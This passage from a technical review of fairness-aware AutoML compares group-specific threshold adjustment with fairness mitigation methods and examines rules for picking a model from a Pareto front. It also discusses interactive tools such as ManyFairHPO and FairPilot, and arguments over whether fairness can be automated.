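One trained model yields a whole Pareto front. Along this front, halving DEO raises error by 0.005, and removing the other half raises it by another 0.013.

Thresholds can match more elaborate methods because any set of yes-or-no decisions gives each group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The error, DSP, DEO and DFP depend only on those rates, the base rates and the group sizes. If a model ranks people within every group at least as well as another model, so that its ROC curves lie on or above the other's, thresholds can match or improve on the other model's rates, sometimes with a little randomisation. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's probability of a positive outcome, adjusting them afterwards is close to optimal among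 all predictors with equal error rates.

#### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested this on the newer census tasks, which have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows, and on a medical survey with 49,075 rows. They combined four ordinary model types with five fairness methods to get 20 algorithms. They trained 50 random configurations of each, or 1,000 models per experiment. They also repeated the census tasks with two racial groups instead of four, which brought the total to 11,000 models. The random configurations also indirectly tested fairness-aware AutoML, which tunes ordinary models to find fair ones.

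Models that differ in both accuracy and fairness are hard to compare. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap in error rates between groups of 0.20, while a fairness method produces a model with an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.05. Neither dominates the other, and the second model's result may come from better scores or from a better way of equalising error rates. Cruz and Hardt address this by "unprocessing" the second model, which means choosing new thresholds that maximise its accuracy and ignore fairness. If its accuracy rises to only 0.79, the ordinary model has the better scores, and adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds to reduce its gap to 0.05 should give an accuracy of at least 0.78.

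The full procedure was:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on the validation data.
2. Pick the one with the highest accuracy.
3. For each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, find the thresholds that give the lowest error. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software solves quickly.
4. Compare the resulting front with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

In every experiment, the front from that single model matched or dominated all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. The gaps between groups were often large to begin with. On the income task with four racial groups, the most accurate model's true or false positive rates differed by 0.38 between two of the groups, compared with 0.16 when only the two largest groups were included.

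Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, and most of the added time went on scoring the data used to set the thresholds. By contrast, exponentiated gradient and a related method, grid search reduction, took 10 to 100 times as long to fit as ordinary boosted trees. Over the whole study, the median job took 10.3 minutes, but a few very slow methods raised the mean to 112 minutes.

### What this means for fairness-aware searches

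If the finding holds for a user's data, most methods for trading accuracy against error-rate gaps are unnecessary. If an ordinary fit takes one minute, a search of 200 configurations for accuracy alone takes a little over three hours, and adjusting thresholds then adds the fair end of the Pareto front in seconds. The same search would take between 33 and 333 hours if every trial used exponentiated gradient. In these experiments, the slower methods did not find better models that would justify the extra time.

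Adjusting thresholds does not make a model faster, so runtime still needs a search. But the search could have two objectives instead of three. The user would search for models with good scores and short runtimes, then adjust the thresholds of each model on that front to improve fairness. No one appears to have tested this design. It would also avoid selecting configurations by their noisy fairness gaps, although the thresholds would still depend on a limited validation set.

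Mitigation methods could still be worth including in such a search because they may improve accuracy. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the model with the best accuracy after unprocessing came from a pipeline that included a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the method producing more accurate scores. They suggest that slow methods may benefit from the extra computation they use, and cite work which found that fairness constraints can help models generalise.

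The result also casts doubt on comparisons in which a search beats mitigation methods. *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (Das and Dooley, 2023) searches over the architecture and training hyperparameters of neural networks for tabular data, with accuracy and fairness as objectives. The resulting networks dominated existing mitigation methods. Such a search can outperform them just by finding a network with better scores. Unprocessing the networks would show whether the fairness objective contributed anything more.

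### Where thresholds fall short

The most practical objection to group-specific thresholds is that they require each person's protected attribute at the time of the decision, while a fairness-aware search requires it only for the people in the validation data. With such a search, a lender could measure gaps on a sample of customers who volunteered their race, choose a model, and then apply it to people whose race the lender does not know.

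Using the attribute in this way may also be unlawful. An applicant from one group who scores 0.52 could be refused while one from another group who scores 0.45 is accepted, solely because of group membership. American law has expressly banned different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991. Rules differ between countries and sectors, but many lawyers would treat such a system as direct discrimination.

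This objection also applies to some of the alternatives. FairRF leaves the test data unchanged, so its forests use people's real sex or race when they make predictions. EDCA kept protected attributes in many of its pipelines. A search avoids the problem only if it excludes those attributes from the model's inputs and uses them solely to measure the gaps. Cruz and Hardt's experiments do not show how thresholds would compare with the best model under that restriction.

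Equalising error rates exactly can also require randomisation, so that two identical applicants get different decisions. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which allowing a gap of 0.05 makes randomisation unnecessary, which is a good reason not to insist on a gap of 0.

The evidence is also limited to equalised odds. The reasoning about ROC curves extends to DSP but not to ABROCA, which does not depend on the thresholds. Reducing ABROCA requires changing the scores themselves, so a search over models still makes sense for that metric. Intersectional subgroups are difficult because some are very small. Cruz and Hardt used at most four groups, while the smallest of the 30 subgroups in EDCA's version of Adult have too few people to set a reliable threshold.

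Dataset size also matters because the proof assumes scores that are close to the best possible. Boosted trees can plausibly provide such scores with a million rows, but Cruz and Hardt accept that scores may be further from optimal on the medical survey, the smallest dataset in the study, where the confidence intervals were also wide. Researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing is clearly worse than training a fair model directly. Cruz and Hardt found no such cases among their 11,000 models, but they did not test images or text.

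Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS, citing problems with how the data were collected, and German Credit, because an encoding fault makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. FairRF's two largest reductions in DSP were on those datasets.

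## Choosing a model from the front

A search over error, DSP and training time would return all seven models in the earlier example except E. The user can deploy only one of these six. Several rules can choose one automatically, but they don't all choose the same model, and some give a different result when training time is measured in a different unit.

### Four rules and seven models

Many rules first rescale each objective so that the best value on the front becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1:

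| Model | Error | DSP | Training time | Scaled error | Scaled DSP | Scaled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.18 | 60 s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 40 s | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.09 | 5 s | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2 s | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.17 | 0.11 | 50 s | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| F | 0.24 | 0 | 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.165 | 0.12 | 1 s | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

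The simplest rule is to set a limit on the fairness gap and choose the most accurate model within it, which requires no rescaling. With a DSP of at most 0.10, that model is B.

Another rule is to choose the knee point, where the front bends most sharply. Moving away from a knee improves one objective a little and makes another much worse. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) finds the knee by drawing a straight line between the two ends of the scaled front and taking the point farthest from it. On error and DSP, the line runs from A to F. B is 0.24 away from it, C 0.21 and D 0.20, so B is the knee.

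*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (Paparella, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that can be used with three objectives. This version draws many random sets of weights and picks the model that most often has the lowest weighted sum. On the scaled objectives, C has the lowest sum for 28% of all possible weights, F for 27% and D for 26%, so a run with a few hundred random draws could easily pick any of the three, including the useless F.

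A third rule is to choose the model closest to the ideal point, which combines the best value on each objective. After scaling, the ideal point is (0, 0, 0). C is 0.54 from it and D is 0.61, so C is chosen. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) used this rule because its authors expected it not to favour any one objective.

The minimax rule, which is the Chebyshev form with equal weights, picks the model whose largest scaled objective is smallest. It also picks C, whose largest value is 0.50. The next best is D, with 0.60.

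The choices depend on which objectives count and how one scales them:

| Rule | Error and DSP, scaled | All three, scaled | All three, scaled after taking log of time | All three, unscaled, time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP ≤ 0.10, then lowest error | B | B | B | B |
| Knee point | B | C | F | F |
| Closest to ideal | C | C | D | F |
| Minimax | C | C | D | F |

Without scaling, one second of runtime counts as much as the difference between a perfect model and one that is always wrong, so the fastest model wins. If runtime is measured in minutes, the last two rules pick D instead.

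An objective with very small values, by contrast, hardly affects the distance to the ideal point unless it is scaled. Paparella and colleagues compared models that rank search results on two objectives, ranking quality and seconds per document. The times were a few millionths of a second, so choosing the model closest to the ideal point without scaling picked the slowest one on the front. A rule based on each model's own hypervolume picked one that was about eight times as fast and almost as good, with a quality score of 0.518 instead of 0.523. They note that this choice depended on the reference point.

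Paparella and colleagues also describe finding the knee by measuring the angle at each point on the front. Stretching an axis changes these angles, so the result can depend on scaling, although they list the method as needing none. For the models here, the largest angle is at B if error and DSP are both fractions, but at F if DSP is in percentage points and error remains a fraction.

Scaling each objective to the range from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units but also sets rates of exchange between the objectives. In this example, 1 percentage point of error is worth 1.8 points of DSP or 6 seconds of training. Nobody chose these rates, which follow from the extreme models A and F that few users would want to deploy.

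#### Ranks instead of values

*COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) proposes replacing each objective value with the model's rank among all the models on that objective, then applying a rule such as weighted minimax. A user can then think of every objective in the same terms, such as being in the best 20%.

A test of COPA used a public leaderboard of 2,148 language models, with average score and carbon dioxide emissions as equally weighted objectives. A plain sum of the objectives picked a model in the top 1% for score but about 87% of the way down the list for emissions. Another common method picked a model with almost the lowest emissions, but it ranked about 91% of the way down for score. COPA picked a model in roughly the top 18% on both.

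Among the seven models, minimax on ranks picks C, whatever the unit of time. But the ranks depend on which other models the search tried, as does the quantile scaling used to evaluate MO-ASHA. Suppose the search had also tried four slow models with errors above 0.24 and DSPs between 0.03 and 0.08. D dominates all four, so no one would deploy them. But they would push C from third to seventh on DSP, and the rule would then pick D.

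These rules are useful for producing a shortlist or a default. They do not remove the need for preferences, because the choice of rule and scale implies a preference even if the user never states one. Some of their developers nevertheless present them as removing that need. For example, *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) offers a method for finding knees that does not require the user to state preferences.

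### Systems that ask people

#### ManyFairHPO

Robertson and colleagues built ManyFairHPO so that people can see how fairness metrics conflict before they set weights. An evolutionary algorithm optimises F1 and several fairness metrics together. Users then examine the conflicts, discuss what harm each might cause and assign weights. The system picks the model with the lowest weighted sum.

The experiments used four fairness metrics: DSP, DEO, the average of DEO and DFP, and individual fairness. The last is meant to measure how often people with the same true outcome get different predictions. The printed formula instead counts pairs with different outcomes, which would penalise a perfect model, so it is probably a misprint.

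The system measures the conflict between metrics i and j by their contrast:

C(i, j) = HV_j(P_j) − HV_j(P_i)

P_i is the front from a search over F1 and metric i, and HV_j is the normalised hypervolume on F1 and metric j. A large contrast means that a search for metric i does badly on metric j. With random forests on Adult, the contrast between individual fairness and DEO was 0.337, a strong conflict. On COMPAS, a search for a low DSP did better on DEO than a search for a low DEO, with a contrast of −0.171. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the metrics interact. Whatever the reason, a negative contrast means that the search for metric j missed good models, because a perfect search for metric j would do at least as well on it as any other search.

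The ManyFairHPO researchers tested their method on five datasets with three model types, running each search ten times with 1,000 configurations per run. The method's hypervolumes correlated at 0.991 with those from separate searches for each metric. The researchers conclude that the fronts are similar, which would mean that one search can replace four. The correlation alone does not establish this, because the hypervolumes could correlate just as strongly if ManyFairHPO's fronts were all slightly worse.

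In 9 of 12 comparisons on DSP, and in 7 of 12 on the average of DEO and DFP, ManyFairHPO also dominated exponentiated gradient in all ten trials. However, Robertson and colleagues applied exponentiated gradient only to the most accurate configuration in each case.

In their case study of law school admissions, a university wants high academic standards and its diversity committee wants more equal admission rates, so they agree to weight F1 and DSP at 0.5 each. They compare two models with similar errors. The one chosen for group fairness accepts 5 percentage points more Black applicants than the one chosen for individual fairness, and lowers DSP from 0.23 to 0.18. Of those 5 points, 3 are qualified applicants and 2 are unqualified. The university and the committee worry that the unqualified students will struggle and that their results will reinforce prejudice, so they change the weights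 to 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for DSP and 0.3 for individual fairness.

The university and the committee are fictional, the study had no real users, and no one measured whether the feared harm would occur. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about such harms. In their table of possible consequences when a model satisfies one metric by violating another, nine of the twelve entries are question marks.

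The system also assumes that people can express their priorities as weights. The method in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) instead shows the user pairs of Pareto fronts, asks which they prefer, and uses the answers to learn a score that guides the rest of the search.

#### HAMLET4Fairness

In *HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026), experts and data scientists write rules in a logical language before the search starts. A rule can require or forbid a step, or fix the order of steps, for example by requiring bias mitigation before feature engineering (creating or selecting columns).

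The system treats each rule and each possible pipeline as an argument. A rule attacks every pipeline that breaks it, and the search leaves out the pipelines that lose. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the system enforces neither until a person decides between them. ParEGO then searches the remaining pipelines for predictive performance and fairness. Afterwards, the system looks for patterns in the good and bad pipelines and proposes new rules for people to accept or reject.

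Giovanelli and colleagues tested this on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, giving each method 60 minutes and measuring fairness across intersections of protected attributes. All the methods reached similar hypervolumes on German Credit, but on Adult and COMPAS the best results came from combining initial rules with rules learned during the search. Initial rules helped most in the first ten minutes, as one would expect from a smaller search space.

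No users took part in these tests either, and the system automatically accepted any proposed rule that passed fixed thresholds. Some of the rules needed a human decision. On German Credit, the system proposed both forbidding certain preparation steps, because of their effect on fairness, and requiring them, because they improved balanced accuracy. The experiments show that good rules can speed up a search, but not that people would write good rules or settle such conflicts well.

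#### FairPilot and a study with real users

*FairPilot* (Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues, 2023) lets users explore the front after training. It trains a model for every combination in a grid of model types and hyperparameters, and records accuracy and several fairness metrics for each. It then draws the fronts as interactive charts. Users can switch between metrics without retraining and see a model's hyperparameters by pointing at it.

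In a case study, Di Carlo and colleagues predicted which American students would earn at least a bachelor's degree. They compared white and Asian students with Black, Hispanic and multiracial students. Random forests were the most accurate, while support vector machines had the most equal false positive rates. Moving from the most accurate model to the fairest one lowered accuracy by 10% and improved fairness by 25%. For decision trees and equal opportunity, accuracy fell by 3% and fairness improved by 7%, which is almost the same ratio. The researchers explored the charts themselves and did not run a user study.

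In *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023) asked 54 students of data science and software engineering to find good models for three datasets with three toolkits, including their own fairkit-learn, which shows the Pareto front. The students chose models that balanced fairness and quality better with fairkit-learn than with either of the other toolkits, though AI Fairness 360 may be better for people who care only about fairness. Even with the front in view, some students failed to pick the fairest models. The study supports showing people a front, but its participants were all students with technical training, rather than officials, managers or people subject to a model's predictions.

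### Can fairness be automated?

Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness cannot be automated. They argue that a fairness metric is a simplified stand-in for a value that philosophers, lawyers and social scientists still dispute, so a model can satisfy the metric and still be unfair. In an example they borrow from Dwork and colleagues, an employer equalises selection rates by interviewing the least qualified women who apply. DSP improves, but hardly any of these women get past the interview. The metrics also conflict, so someone has to decide which matters most.

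Their second premise is that data can reflect past injustice, as when people from poorer families had fewer chances of a good education. Data can also measure the wrong thing, as when arrests stand in for crimes. Finding either problem requires knowing how people collected the data, because the data alone does not show it.

The third premise is that much of the harm arises outside the model. Before any search begins, a city might have to choose between using machine learning to detect welfare fraud and using it to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. After the search, a judge may follow some risk scores and ignore others, and these decisions affect the data used to train later models. The best remedy may also lie outside the model. If a high risk score led to community service instead of jail, false positives would do less harm even if the predictions stayed the same.

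Weerts and colleagues conclude that people who know the context must guide the work and keep revising it. They do not reject fairness-aware AutoML, because the same problems affect hand-built models.

#### What a visible front adds

One reply is that a front makes the value judgement explicit. Javaloy and colleagues point out that anyone who picks a model compares the objectives somehow, whether or not they say how. A team that deploys A because it is the most accurate has in effect decided that lowering DSP by 0.08 is not worth a 0.01 increase in error. If the front is visible, others can see that B was available and ask the team to justify its choice. Weerts and colleagues accept much of this and prefer fronts to fixed limits when requirements are still under discussion.

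The reply is convincing for trade-offs between the quantities on the chart. It partly answers the first premise, since a chart can show several metrics side by side, but it does not answer the other two.

Suppose that half the people in each of two equally large groups reoffend, but the police record 80% of the reoffending in one group and 40% in the other. One model predicts perfectly who will reoffend, and another predicts perfectly who will have a record of it. A search can score them only against the records:

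| Model | Error | DSP | DEO | DFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts reoffending | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Predicts records | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The second model dominates the first on error, DEO and DFP. The first model is right about everyone, but it would never appear on the front, so people choosing from the front would not consider it. Adding DSP as an objective brings it back, but it then appears to give up a great deal of accuracy. Only someone who knew about the policing could interpret the chart correctly.

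#### The authority of numbers

A front can also make a choice look better founded than it is. Weerts and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. They cite a study in which practitioners took the output of tools for explaining models at face value. A chart of "optimal" models invites the same reaction, although the models are optimal only for the chosen metrics, data and search space. The chart can also hide how uncertain the estimates are, as with the AutoxgboostMC models whose tiny gaps grew on new data.

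A table in FairPilot's case study lists eight decision trees as the Pareto points for accuracy and predictive parity, but some of them do not belong on the front. If higher parity scores are better, the last tree is best on both measures and dominates the other seven, and if lower scores are better, at least three of the eight are still dominated. A user who trusted the table could therefore choose a dominated model. The columns for predictive parity and predictive equality are also identical in every row, although the two metrics measure different things.

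This risk is a reason to present fronts more carefully, but they should still be shown. Without a front, the team would still choose a model, and outsiders would have less to question. Weerts and colleagues recommend warning users when a group is too small for a reliable estimate, and designing tools to make users stop and think before they accept a result. They also suggest relating metrics to real quantities. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, half in each group. Moving from B to C would add about 100 wrong decisions and reduce the difference between the numbers approved in the two groups from 500 to 450. Applicants and managers can discuss those figures without knowing what DSP is, and can also ask whether the lender's records are a fair measure of who would repay.
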